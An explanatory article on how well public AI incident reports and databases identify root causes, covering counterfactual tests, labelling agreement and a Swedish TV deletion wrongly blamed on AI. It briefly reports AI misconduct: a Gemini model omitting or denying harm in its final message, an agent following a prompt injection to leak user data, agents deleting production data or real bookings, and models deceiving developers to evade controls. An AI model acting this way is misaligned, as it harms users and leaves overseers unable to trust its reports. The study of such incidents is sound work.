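# How accurately public AI incident reports identify root causes

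## What a claim about a root cause says, and what would make it true

An AI incident report is a public account of an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or came close to it. Most readers encounter these reports as news stories, but incident database editors, companies explaining a failure of their own product and, less often, official investigators also publish them. Many reports offer an explanation for the event, such as that the model made something up, an attacker tricked it, or an employee gave it too much access. Regulators, insurers and engineers act on these explanations, so a wrong one can lead them to fix the wrong thing.

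### Incidents and causal accounts

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. This definition follows the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue whose editors admit any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). An event can therefore enter the catalogue before anyone has shown that the AI caused anything. A near miss is an event in which harm would have followed if the circumstances had been slightly different. The editors' example is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

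*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares current definitions of an AI incident and finds that they disagree on whether near misses count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The European Union's AI Act also requires actual harm for a "serious incident", whereas California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's glossary, *Investigation report terminology*, uses "accident" for events with real consequences and "incident" for those that only had the potential for them, so a reader from aviation may assume an "AI incident" is milder than it is.

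A causal account is a report's explanation of why the harm happened. It may name one or more root causes, since an incident can have several. A root cause is a cause whose removal would have prevented the harm and would prevent its recurrence. The textbook chapter *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* treats recurrence as the distinguishing part of that definition, because many factors explain a particular incident but only the root causes threaten future safety. A contributing factor is a condition that made the harm more likely or worse but was not enough to produce it alone. Removing it makes the harm rarer or milder, but the harm can still occur. Misattribution means naming a cause that did not produce the harm, or presenting one of several causes as the only one.

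### Cause as a difference in outcomes

Suppose a hotel group tidies its booking system with an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. An employee asks the agent to cancel the test bookings left over from staff training, and it cancels 340 real reservations. The hotel group explains that the tool that fetches bookings cuts each record short, so the agent never received the field that marks a guest as real.

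That explanation is true only if the guests would have kept their rooms, or at least lost them less often, had the tool passed on the whole record. This is a counterfactual claim, which lawyers call the "but for" test. The ATSB uses the same test to define a contributing factor as one without which the accident would probably not have happened, or would have been less serious, or another contributing factor would not have arisen. "Probably" means a likelihood of at least about 66%, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" of a civil court.

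Nobody can go back and repeat the afternoon with the tool repaired. Paeth and colleagues call causality "inherently counterfactual" for this reason and accept that the answer is sometimes unattainable. With software, however, an experimenter can often rebuild the situation and run it many times. Many runs are necessary because a language model can choose differently on each one. The experimenter then compares two probabilities:

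τ = Pr[harm | cause present] − Pr[harm | cause removed]

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, use this formula to test public reports about agents. They treat a report as a claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, the agent's action and the resulting harm. They write the two conditions as do(H) and do(¬H), where H is the hazard and "do" means that the experimenter sets it. Setting the hazard matters because hazards in the world occur alongside other factors. Hotels whose tools cut records short may also have older software and busier staff, and comparing them with other hotels would mix the effects of all three.

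Suppose the experimenter runs the hotel's task 20 times with the shortened records and 20 times with complete ones, changing nothing else. The agent cancels real bookings in 8 of the runs with shortened records and in none of the runs with complete ones. The estimate is τ = 8/20 − 0/20 = 0.4. If the shortened records made no difference, all eight harmful runs would fall in the shortened-record group only about once in 600 such experiments. The hotel's explanation looks sound, although a shortened record does not always lead to the mistake, since the agent avoided it in the other 12 runs with shortened records.

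Suppose the agent had also cancelled real bookings in 6 of the 20 runs with complete records. Then τ is 0.1, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few runs. Even if the gap is real, most of the harm would have happened anyway. Wang and colleagues count a report as correct for a given model whenever τ is above zero, which is a reasonable test of whether something is a cause at all but a weak test of whether removing it would solve the problem.

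A positive τ also shows only that shortened records can cause this harm, while the hotel claims that they did so on the day. ATSB investigators make the same distinction using engines. If one manufacturing fault causes 51% of failures in a certain type of engine, that figure alone does not establish why the next engine failed. Someone has to find evidence of the fault in that engine. The equivalent evidence for the hotel would be a log showing that the records reached the agent with the field missing.

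The bare counterfactual test can also count too many things as causes. In another of the ATSB's examples, a train driver arrives ten minutes late, the train leaves ten minutes late, and it hits a bus at a level crossing. Had the driver been punctual, there would have been no collision, yet no sensible investigator would list the lateness as a factor. Over many journeys, late trains would hit buses no more often than punctual ones, so τ is about zero. The result also depends on what the experimenter removes and what stays the same. In a second example, a crew takes off in a crosswind above the operator's limit and strikes objects that maintenance workers left on the runway. A crew that obeyed the limit would have stayed on the ground and hit nothing, so comparing the two would wrongly implicate the wind. The right comparison is with a takeoff in calm air, in which the objects would still be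 on the runway.

### Four levels at which an answer can be true

Even if the experiment supports the hotel's explanation, that explanation is only one of several true ones. At the level of model behaviour, the agent took a missing field as proof that a booking was a test, and it did not check. In the software around the model, the tool shortened the records and then accepted 340 cancellations without asking anyone to confirm. In the deployment, the hotel's technical staff had let the agent write to the live booking system when a copy would have done. In the organisation, a manager had heard about a smaller mix-up in the spring, but nobody had the job of following it up. The model's developer, the tool's maker, the technical staff and the management could each have made a different change, and any one of those changes would probably have saved the bookings.

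Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, similarly separate system factors, such as training and design, from contextual factors, such as the task and the material the agent reads. Both can lead to "cognitive errors", which are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and are closest to the harm. In their example, a malicious web page contains a prompt injection, which is text planted for an agent to read and follow as an instruction. The agent follows it and sends a user's private information to a stranger. Poor screening of the agent's inputs and the malicious page are both true causes. Better screening would address the first, and blocking known malicious sites would address the second.

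Reports that stop at the model's behaviour tend to be the least useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, gives the example of an analysis that ends at "the chatbot hallucinated". The cause could be poisoned training data, a hostile prompt or a flaw in the developer's standing instructions, and each calls for different prevention. The paper also recommends examining the institution, for instance whether the company using the system ignored warnings from testing. Aviation investigators do this routinely, and space agencies sometimes do. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, earlier inquiries into thruster failures on Boeing's Starliner capsule had stopped before identifying even the direct cause. The later investigation named three root causes, the first being NASA's hands-off management of Boeing.

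Evidence is usually weaker for organisational causes than for the immediate failure. ATSB investigators judge each link in a causal chain separately: the staff roster probably caused the fatigue, the fatigue probably caused the error, and the error probably caused the ship to run aground. If each link is 70% likely and the links are independent, the whole chain is about 34% likely. The ATSB accepts this because its purpose is to find things worth fixing, not to assign liability. A reader should still treat "management caused the accident" as a less certain claim than "the valve failed".

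### The objection that complex failures have no root cause

Some safety researchers reject the search for a root cause, which the physician Richard Cook calls "fundamentally wrong" in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argues that hospitals, power plants and transport networks have many layers of defence that stop most single faults, so a serious accident requires several faults at once, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. In his view, calling one of them the root cause satisfies a social need to blame something specific and does not describe how the system failed.

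The argument has spread well beyond medicine. *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), an essay on outages in computing infrastructure, adopts it and adds that engineers who find failure uncomfortable rush the investigation and oversimplify the cause. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that tracing a chain of events tends to pick out technical faults and operator errors and miss the wider system. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) likewise recommends asking how various factors contributed. *What if everybody did everything right?* (Hochstein, 2024) suggests assuming that everyone involved made the best decision they could with the information they had, then asking how the incident could still have happened.

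Some direct evidence suggests that AI failures can have several causes. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions from rebuilt incidents and had the model redo its choice at the harmful step after changing one thing, such as adding a warning or removing pressure from the task. They found at least one cause in 118 sessions, and several in 62 of those. So in more than half of the sessions with an identified cause, naming only one would have been a misattribution.

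The objection is right that the phrase "the root cause" wrongly implies that there is only one. But causal claims are still meaningful, because removing a fault that was necessary for the harm would, by definition, have prevented it. A report that lists a dozen interacting conditions without identifying which changes would prevent a repeat gives little help to whoever has to decide what to change.

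Cook's answer is that fixes aimed at the end of the chain achieve little, because hidden faults shift constantly and the identical accident was very unlikely to recur anyway. This seems less convincing for AI products than for hospitals. As Paeth and colleagues point out, an AI system that stays the same can fail many people in nearly the same way, because many people use it. If forty hotels run the same booking tool, the same accident could happen at any of them, and one repair would prevent it at all forty.

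Working investigators have mostly found ways to do their job despite the objection. In 1983, the ATSB's predecessor was criticised during a tribunal hearing for listing a pilot's action as the sole cause of an accident. The ATSB now normally avoids the word "cause". Its investigators list every factor that passes their tests, do not rank factors by how much each contributed, and judge importance by the risk to future operations. They keep looking further back as long as they find significant problems that some organisation could practicably address. Under *Assessment And Reporting Guidance 14*, written for American nuclear facilities, investigators still follow an older style and select the one root cause whose correction would prevent recurrence most widely. That root cause must explain the direct cause without repeating it, so "The agent cancelled the bookings because it made an error"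 would not qualify.

### Four questions and four verdicts

A report can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to ask four questions separately. Are its facts right? Was an AI system involved in the way it describes? Is the named cause really a cause? Is the account complete enough to act on?

Each claim can receive one of four verdicts, and the claims in a single newspaper story might receive all four between them. A claim is confirmed if a primary source supports it as it stands. The primary source is the most first-hand record available, such as logs, an investigator's report, the company's own statement or the victim's account. A claim is corrected if the source supports it after changes that leave its substance intact, and contradicted if the evidence goes against it. Otherwise, the verdict is "cannot be determined".

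| Question | What a checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts right? | The story has 400 lost bookings; the log has 340 | Corrected |
| Was an AI system involved as described? | The log shows the agent sending the cancellations | Confirmed |
| Is the named cause a cause? | The story blames a hacker; complete logs show no outside instruction | Contradicted |
| Is the account complete enough to act on? | The hotel has not disclosed whether other safeguards were missing | Cannot be determined |

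Results on the first two questions do not carry over to the third. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with their most detailed sources. They confirmed 168, corrected 76, found 2 contradicted and could not confirm 7. Most corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model. One of the contradicted records came from a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of Swedish television. The broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. These figures suggest that checking usually confirms the basic facts of catalogued incidents, after some corrections. They do not show how often the named causes are right, since a source can confirm that a company blamed something without confirming that the company was correct.

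People often confuse claims that the evidence contradicts with claims that cannot be determined. Wang and colleagues warn that failing to reproduce an incident does not prove the report false, because the report may have left out whatever led the agent to its mistake. The ATSB's category "other factor that increased risk" covers both factors that probably did not contribute and factors for which there was too little evidence to decide. One classification scheme in the AI Incident Database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and a reader who ignores the "potential" label will mistake a possible cause for an established one.

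### What agreement between labellers shows

Researchers who study hundreds of incidents cannot investigate each one. They read the reports, assign each a cause from a fixed list, and check the labels by having a second person or a language model label the same reports. The usual measure of the result is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

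Suppose two people label 100 incidents as either "model error" or "deployment error", each uses both labels equally often, and they agree on 80. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on about 50. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The correction matters most when one label dominates. If both people choose "model error" 90% of the time, chance alone gives 82% agreement, and the same 80 matches yield a kappa slightly below zero. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, a second round of labelling matched the first in 66 of 72 incidents on whether an attacker was present, but in only 55 on the root cause. The kappas were still similar, at 0.68 and 0.70, respectively. Most of the incidents had no attacker, so agreement on that point was more likely by chance.

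Agreement between labellers doesn't test whether a label is true. Two labellers who read the same newspaper story about a hacker at the hotel will both write "attack" and agree perfectly, even though the label is false. Shared rules can also raise agreement. Wang and colleagues' labellers worked from summaries of the reports and, where a report named several causes, chose the one closest to the agent's decision. That is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it always favours causes in the model's behaviour over causes in the organisation. Refining instructions can also raise agreement. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), kappa between a language model's labels and human ones rose from 0.66 to 0.85 as the researchers refined the wording of the model's prompt. The changes made the model's labels match the human ones more closely but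 added no information about the incidents.

Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, attribute the difficulty of identifying root causes to the records, which describe an incident's observable features much better than its underlying factors. Identifying those factors may require access to the system's inputs and outputs, its training data or the model's internal parameters. More labellers reading the same news story would still have none of this information.

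## Reading the cause recorded in an incident database

People who want to know why AI systems fail, and how often each cause occurs, usually turn to an incident database. The main ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. All four depend on news stories and other public documents, so any cause they record is at best a careful interpretation of someone else's account.

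### Where the records come from

The public and specialists submit documents, such as news articles and court filings, to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Editors write the incident records and attach each document to a record as a "report". The records have no field for a root cause. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists their fields as a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the developer, the deployer, the harmed party, the systems involved and an optional note.

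Editors apply the "but for" test to the AI system's involvement before admitting an event to the database. The test establishes whether AI played a part, but not why the system failed. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that a system can be "implicated" without being solely responsible, and without anyone having proved a technical defect. They write that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

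People also review the entries in the AIAAIC Repository, which includes controversies as well as incidents. The OECD's monitor works automatically. Its data come from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD site showed about 18,935 entries on November 10, 2026, and about 19,660 on December 5, a rise of roughly 29 a day. Many of these entries are hazards, not incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor in September 2026. After screening the OECD's events for actual harm and merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents since 2016, including 6,129 from the OECD.

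The MIT tracker collects no incidents of its own. A language model reads the AIID's reports and assigns each incident a set of labels.

The table below compares the four databases. The AIID and AIAAIC sizes come from a snapshot taken on June 17, 2026 for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). The comparison of what each database records draws on *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the others and presents a new catalogue for AI agents.

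| Database | Size | What it records about cause |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,505 incidents | Nothing required; outside contributors add optional labels to some incidents |
| AIAAIC Repository | 2,249 incidents and controversies | Labels for risk, harm, sector, system and governance; a cause appears only if the text mentions one |
| OECD monitor | About 19,660 incidents and hazards | Labels for harm, severity, people affected and place; a cause appears only if the news stories mention one |
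| MIT tracker | The AIID's incidents, relabelled | Who or what caused the harm, whether it was deliberate, and at what stage it arose |

Researchers who want causes from these collections therefore often have to assign them themselves. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analyzes 202 AIAAIC incidents and assigns its own causes to them. Sidhu and colleagues describe a reporting form, designed by the OECD, with questions about whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether overreliance, misuse or human error was involved. But the OECD's incident monitor uses news stories rather than completed forms.

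### What the MIT causal labels answer

The AI Incident Database (AIID) displays three sets of optional labels. The set from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University concerns harms. The MIT labels and a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures concern causes. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, the contributors of each set are responsible for it, so the AIID does not itself vouch for any cause given in the labels.

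The MIT causal labels cover three points. "Entity" is whichever of a human, an AI or something else the report presents as the main cause. "Intent" is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal. "Timing" is whether the problem arose before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page has labels for 988 incidents:

| Label | Most common value | Next | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
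| Entity | AI, 699 | Human, 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional, 560 | Intentional, 416 | 12 |
| Timing | After deployment, 958 | Before deployment, 22 | 8 |

The intent label is useful for separating fraud and deepfakes from accidents, because they call for different kinds of prevention. But none of the three labels explains why a system failed. In the case of the hotel whose agent cancelled 340 real bookings, the labels would be AI, unintentional and after deployment whether the booking tool cut the records short or the model misread complete records. Each fault would need a different repair, made by a different company.

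The entity label is also ambiguous. Its definition puts harmful output under "AI" and the choice of poor training data under "human". When a model produces harmful output because its developers chose poor training data, both values fit, and the choice depends on how far back the labeller traces the cause. Readers therefore cannot work out from the 699 incidents under "AI" how many failures began with a developer's decision. The timing label has a similar weakness, because nearly all reported harm happens while people are using a product, even if the fault has been there since training.

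Other researchers have made the same complaint about these causal factors. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, call them "coarse-grained". *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* criticises them as "incomplete and overly broad" because they do not distinguish an algorithm's failures from those of its developer or the organisation that adopted it.

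Labels like these easily produce good scores, as a pilot study of the tracker shows. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers labelled 10 incidents separately and then agreed on a consensus. Eight language models labelled the same incidents, and on the causal labels every model matched the consensus more often than the reviewers had matched each other. The pilot measured the share of matching labels without correcting for chance, as kappa does. Since 97% of the labelled incidents in the AIID arose after deployment, a program that always answered "after deployment" would nearly always match.

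The reviewers were also told to use only the AIID's reports and to ignore anything else they knew about the incident. This made the comparison with the models fair, but it also meant that neither the reviewers nor the models could have noticed a report that was wrong about the cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository advises readers to treat patterns in the tracker as indicative and to check them with further analysis.

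### How the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme infers a cause

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) does try to explain why a system failed. Its designers, Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, accept that outsiders seldom know the exact cause. Their answer is to work from what the reports make clear towards what an expert can infer. They demonstrate this on an incident in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The labeller goes through six steps:

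1. Name the system's goal from the reports. Here it is plainly "Translation".
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal. The example finds two: Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and a Chinese app rendering "black foreigner" as a racial slur.
3. Gather what specialists know about such systems. Translation models, for instance, do badly in languages for which little training text exists.
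4. Name the technology. A news report mentioned that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine translation, which supports "Neural Network". The labeller also adds "Distributional Learning".
5. Search again, this time for earlier incidents that involve the same technology.
6. Infer the technical failure from all of this, including the failures that labellers assigned to the earlier incidents. The result is "Distributional Bias", roughly a skew in the examples the model learned from, and "Limited Training Data".

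The evidence is weaker for the technology than for the goal, and weakest for the failure. The goal is certain, and the technology comes from a company announcement. For the failure, the closest the example comes to evidence is a news story passage explaining that Arabic has many dialects and that machine translation often gets Arabic wrong. This makes a shortage of training data plausible, but nobody in the quoted passages had looked at Facebook's data or tested whether a system trained on more Arabic would have translated the greeting correctly. The label is therefore an informed guess about this mistake, based on how machine translation handles Arabic in general.

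Pittaras and McGregor designed the labels to give some protection against overconfidence. Each label is marked "known" or "potential" and includes a supporting passage from a report and space for the labeller's reasoning. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a "known" failure "almost certainly" contributed to the incident and a "potential" one "probably" did. These terms describe how sure the labeller was. "Known" does not mean that anyone examined the system, so readers should still check the supporting passage.

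Their pilot, presented in 2023, covered 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database at the time. The labellers were machine learning and AI safety researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise. They found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, which fits the objection that complex failures rarely have just one. Of their labels, 48.68% were "known" and 51.32% were "potential".

That near-even split probably overstates how often causes were known, because it also covers goals and technologies. The averages in the pilot imply about 304 labels, of which 148 were "known". About 49 of the labels were goals, which Pittaras and McGregor describe as nearly always known. If every goal was "known", only 99 of the remaining 255 labels were, or 39%. Pittaras and McGregor give no separate figure for causes, but it may well have been lower still, since they describe technologies as knowable "in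 many cases" and leave causes to expert analysis.

GMF labels still cover only part of the AIID. In 2024, 188 of more than 750 incidents, about a quarter, had them, according to Paeth and colleagues. The AIID's current page lists counts for the most common labels but no total, and Sidhu and colleagues noted in July 2026 that no set of labels covered the whole database. Even if the number of incidents with GMF labels had doubled since 2024, about three quarters of the AIID's 1,505 incidents would still lack them.

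The most common labels on that page also show which causes outsiders can see. The most common "known" failures are generalization failure (68 incidents), unsafe exposure or access (47) and lack of transparency (42). The most common "potential" failures are limited dataset (26), distributional bias (25) and generalization failure (24). Limited dataset, incomplete data attribute capture and underfitting all concern how a developer trained a model. They are among the five most common "potential" failures but not among the five most common "known" ones. Several of the common "known" labels describe little more than visible behaviour. For example, "generalization failure" means that a system performed badly on cases unlike those it had learned from, which nearly restates that it failed.

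### Earlier guesses in later counts

GMF labellers consult earlier labels when they decide on a new one. This is reasonable for a single incident, just as it is reasonable for a doctor who cannot examine a patient to consider what similar patients had. It becomes a problem when somebody adds up the labels and treats the totals as evidence of how often each cause occurs.

Suppose a database contains 20 translation incidents. The reports on five of them include solid technical information, and in three of those five the cause was limited training data. The reports on the other 15 contain nothing technical, so the labellers look at the earlier cases and choose the most common cause each time. The database now lists limited training data as the cause of 18 of the 20 incidents, or 90%, although the evidence supports 60% and comes from only five cases. No labeller has done anything wrong, but the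 next one will find 18 precedents for limited training data, only three of which are based on technical information.

Counting only the "known" labels would only partly help. Pittaras and McGregor tell labellers to choose between "known" and "potential" based on everything they have gathered, including the earlier incidents. They also planned to show new labellers what others had chosen, while treating disagreement between labellers as a sign that an incident is hard to diagnose. People who can see one another's answers will tend to agree, so an obscure incident may look like a clear one.

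Kumar and colleagues were more cautious in a similar situation. A second person checked all 487 records in their catalogue but could see the existing labels, so the team did not publish an agreement figure.

Nobody appears to have measured how much this has distorted the AIID's counts. A researcher could do so by having new labellers work on the same incidents with and without access to earlier labels. By 2024 the AIID's "Risk Checklists" used the labels to show developers how systems with similar goals had failed. A wrong guess does little harm there, since it only gives the developer one more thing to check, but a regulator deciding which failures are most common needs better data.

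### Misuse and causes outside the software

GMF labels technical failures, but many incidents involve none. Paeth and colleagues give the example of deepfakes. When a scammer clones a voice or a campaign fabricates a video of its opponent, a person causes the harm, and the generator may be working exactly as its developer intended. This gap is large, because "Malicious actors and misuse" is the largest category in the AIID's MIT labels, with 283 incidents.

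Harm to society as a whole creates a similar difficulty. Paeth and colleagues discuss a report that YouTube's recommendations showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. The software may have performed well by the measure its developers chose, in which case they would need to change the measure. Events that last for years pose another difficulty because the system changes during them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and it is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use.

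Paeth and colleagues say that GMF need not apply to incidents without a technical failure. That is sensible for the scheme, but if labellers skip all of these incidents, the totals will include only technical causes, and people should read them with that in mind.

Even a technical incident can have an important cause that GMF leaves out. Facebook's software mistranslated "good morning", but police officers decided to arrest a man because of that translation. He would probably have stayed free if someone who read Arabic had checked the post. GMF has labels for Facebook's data but none for the officers' decision.

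Researchers who use other lists of causes find other causes. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents and often traced them to poor decisions by organisations and failure to comply with the law. Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents involving generative AI and traced most of them to the way people used the systems. The findings differ partly because the teams chose different incidents and partly because a labeller cannot choose a cause that is not on the list. Li and colleagues also recorded the issues closest to the harm and acknowledged that they could not examine a system's components using only public data, so their results would be unlikely to include, for example, a manager who ignored a warning months earlier.

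### What labelling studies measure

Language models can now label thousands of incidents consistently. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to code all 9,001 of their incidents to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred. On 100 incidents, Cohen's kappa between the model's labels and a human coder's was 0.92.

The instructions limited the model to the database records and the articles they linked to. The model had to support each label with a word-for-word passage, and answer "unknown" or "unclear" if no passage supported one. It treated harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported harm. Rules like these stop a model from inventing details, and the high kappa is good evidence that this model read the material as a careful person would.

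Kappa cannot show whether a source's account of the cause is correct or complete. In August 2023 Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posted an unintelligible image that alarmed some users. The model labelled the incident "lack of capability or robustness", and the supporting passage was Snap's own statement that a software glitch was to blame. Kappa would be just as high if that statement were mistaken or left something out.

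Allmendinger and colleagues have no label for a root cause, and their study did not need one. Their labels cover matters such as the type of risk, who suffered the harm, where it first arose and who provided or operated the system. In another of their examples, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, and 24 workers went to hospital. This incident too has the label "lack of capability or robustness", which is reasonable but doesn't show whether the machine misjudged its grip, somebody stored the can in the wrong place, or the can fell. The 9,001 incidents therefore don't provide statistics on why AI systems fail.

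*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies failures into six types, including model drift, infrastructure and evaluation. A second labeller, an engineer at Meta, received the class definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents and chose the same class as Bajaj for every one, giving a kappa of 1.00. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 86%. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had also written one of the related papers the study cites.

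The borderline cases are more informative than the score. One was an error by a Waymo self-driving car in unusual lighting, which could have counted as model drift or as a failure of evaluation. Both labellers chose evaluation because gaps in the company's test data were "the named cause". They agreed because they had both read the same explanation. In two other cases, involving invented legal advice or citations, both labellers classified the incident by its consequence, legal liability, rather than its mechanism, the model making things up. A reader who takes the class as a cause would be wrong about what caused those two incidents.

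Bajaj also wrote a simple program that assigns classes by searching the titles and descriptions for certain words. It reproduced 49 of the 50 labels in the full dataset. Bajaj developed the word lists on those same 50 incidents, so the result is weak evidence of how well the program would do on new ones, as Bajaj acknowledges. Still, the high match rate means the labels probably follow the wording of the descriptions closely.

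A better test would give labellers the same incidents with the stated cause removed. If they still agreed, the remaining facts would explain some of that agreement. To measure accuracy, though, a researcher would have to compare the labels with evidence the labellers had not seen, such as the findings of an official investigation.

### Causes that nobody may ever know

The AIID's editors do not expect better labelling to solve all of this. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable from facts that are unattainable. Unavailable facts, such as the design of a company's model, are known to somebody but not to the editors, so disclosure would help. Unattainable facts are those nobody can recover, for example because the company kept too few logs or someone destroyed or corrupted them. The developer of a language model may also not know what text a customer fed into it or how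 the customer had connected it to other software. Paeth and colleagues therefore argue that even mandatory reporting would leave some causes unknown.

They propose recording the uncertainty, noting that aviation and cybersecurity investigators also work with missing facts and still produce useful reports. Their main example is GMF's "known" and "potential" labels, which are accompanied by supporting passages and the labellers' reasoning so that later editors can raise or lower a label's confidence as evidence arrives. In the incident records themselves, Atherton and McGregor rely on editors adding "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the evidence calls for it. Someone reading a single record will see these qualifiers, but they are easily lost when a researcher downloads the database and counts rows.

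Kumar and colleagues show how to include the uncertainty in a statistic. They marked 113 of their 487 records as debatable because the one who acted could have been the agent, a person relying on its output, or an attacker. Among the records in which they judged that the agent had acted, 33% involved real harm. They then reclassified the debatable records to make that figure as low and as high as possible, which gave a range of 27% to 42%. Their sources contained too little information about whether safeguards had worked, so they left that subject out of their calculations.

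Counts of causes in the AIID could be reported the same way. Labellers have marked distributional bias as "known" in 39 incidents and as "potential" in 25. If no incident appears under both, a careful writer would report a range of 39 to 64 incidents, state how many incidents were labelled, and make no claim about unlabelled incidents.

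## Checking a news story against its sources

Most of the causes in incident databases began in a news story. A reader who wants to know whether one of them is right has to go back to that story, and usually past it, to whoever first gave the explanation and whoever knows most about the event. The check has five steps:

1. Find the first source. Follow the links and phrases such as "according to" until they stop, and note who supplied the cause: a named witness, an unnamed insider, a spokesperson or a critic on social media.
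2. Find the most detailed source, which is often a later one. It may be a company's postmortem, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, a court filing or the victim's account.
3. Write down in one sentence the cause that each source gives, keeping any qualifications, and compare the two.
4. Search for later corrections, denials and withdrawals, including updates that the publisher added to the original page.
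5. Open the database record and see whether anyone has changed it since the correction.

An agent's own explanation of its mistake is a poor choice for the second step. When Wang and colleagues recreated incidents with current models, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

The fifth step is necessary because corrections do not reach a database automatically. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes how human editors manually attach each new report to an incident in the AI Incident Database. A correction therefore changes a record only if somebody submits it and an editor acts on it. The OECD's monitor has a different weakness. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task, but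 this explanation appears in a summary marked "AI generated". The OECD also asks readers not to report the monitor's information as its official view. A checker should treat such a summary as another retelling of the news, not as a source.

### A deleted television season

By the morning of October 14, 2026, the Swedish tabloid Aftonbladet had reported that an AI agent deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, five weeks before its premiere on TV4. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes.

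Other outlets picked up the story within hours. At 11:11 the Swedish news site Omni published Örn's (2026) *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"), with a headline stating as fact that an AI agent had deleted the whole season. In the text, Örn attributed this to Aftonbladet's sources and added that TV4 had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing of any AI involvement. Eight minutes later the Åland Islands newspaper Ålandstidningen published a news agency's version, *Tekniskt haveri* (2026), with "technical breakdown" in the headline and no mention of AI there or in the summary. Both versions cited the same Aftonbladet story, but their headlines gave different causes.

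The AI version soon spread to other countries. Elmelund (2026) repeated it for Danish readers in *Medie* about two hours after Omni, and Landymore (2026) did so for American readers the same day in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) was more careful, presenting the claim as a question and describing it as disputed.

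TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the season by mistake and that no AI was involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that a backup had also failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

The verdict on the AI explanation is "contradicted", as it was for Wang and colleagues. The evidence against that explanation is fairly strong but not conclusive. TV4 was better placed than an outside newspaper to find out what had happened, and it explicitly ruled out AI. That matters because "human error" alone could also describe an employee who gave an agent too much access. But TV4 had commissioned the series, so it was not neutral, and Priestley's account does not explain how the investigators excluded an agent. Logs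 from Mastiff's server would settle the question.

TV4's version also contains two causes. Someone deleted the files by mistake, and nobody could restore them because the backup had failed. With a working backup, the same mistake might have taken an afternoon to fix. A headline citing only human error is more accurate than one citing an AI agent, but a production company that responded to it by retraining its staff would still have an unreliable backup.

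### What a check of 253 incidents measured

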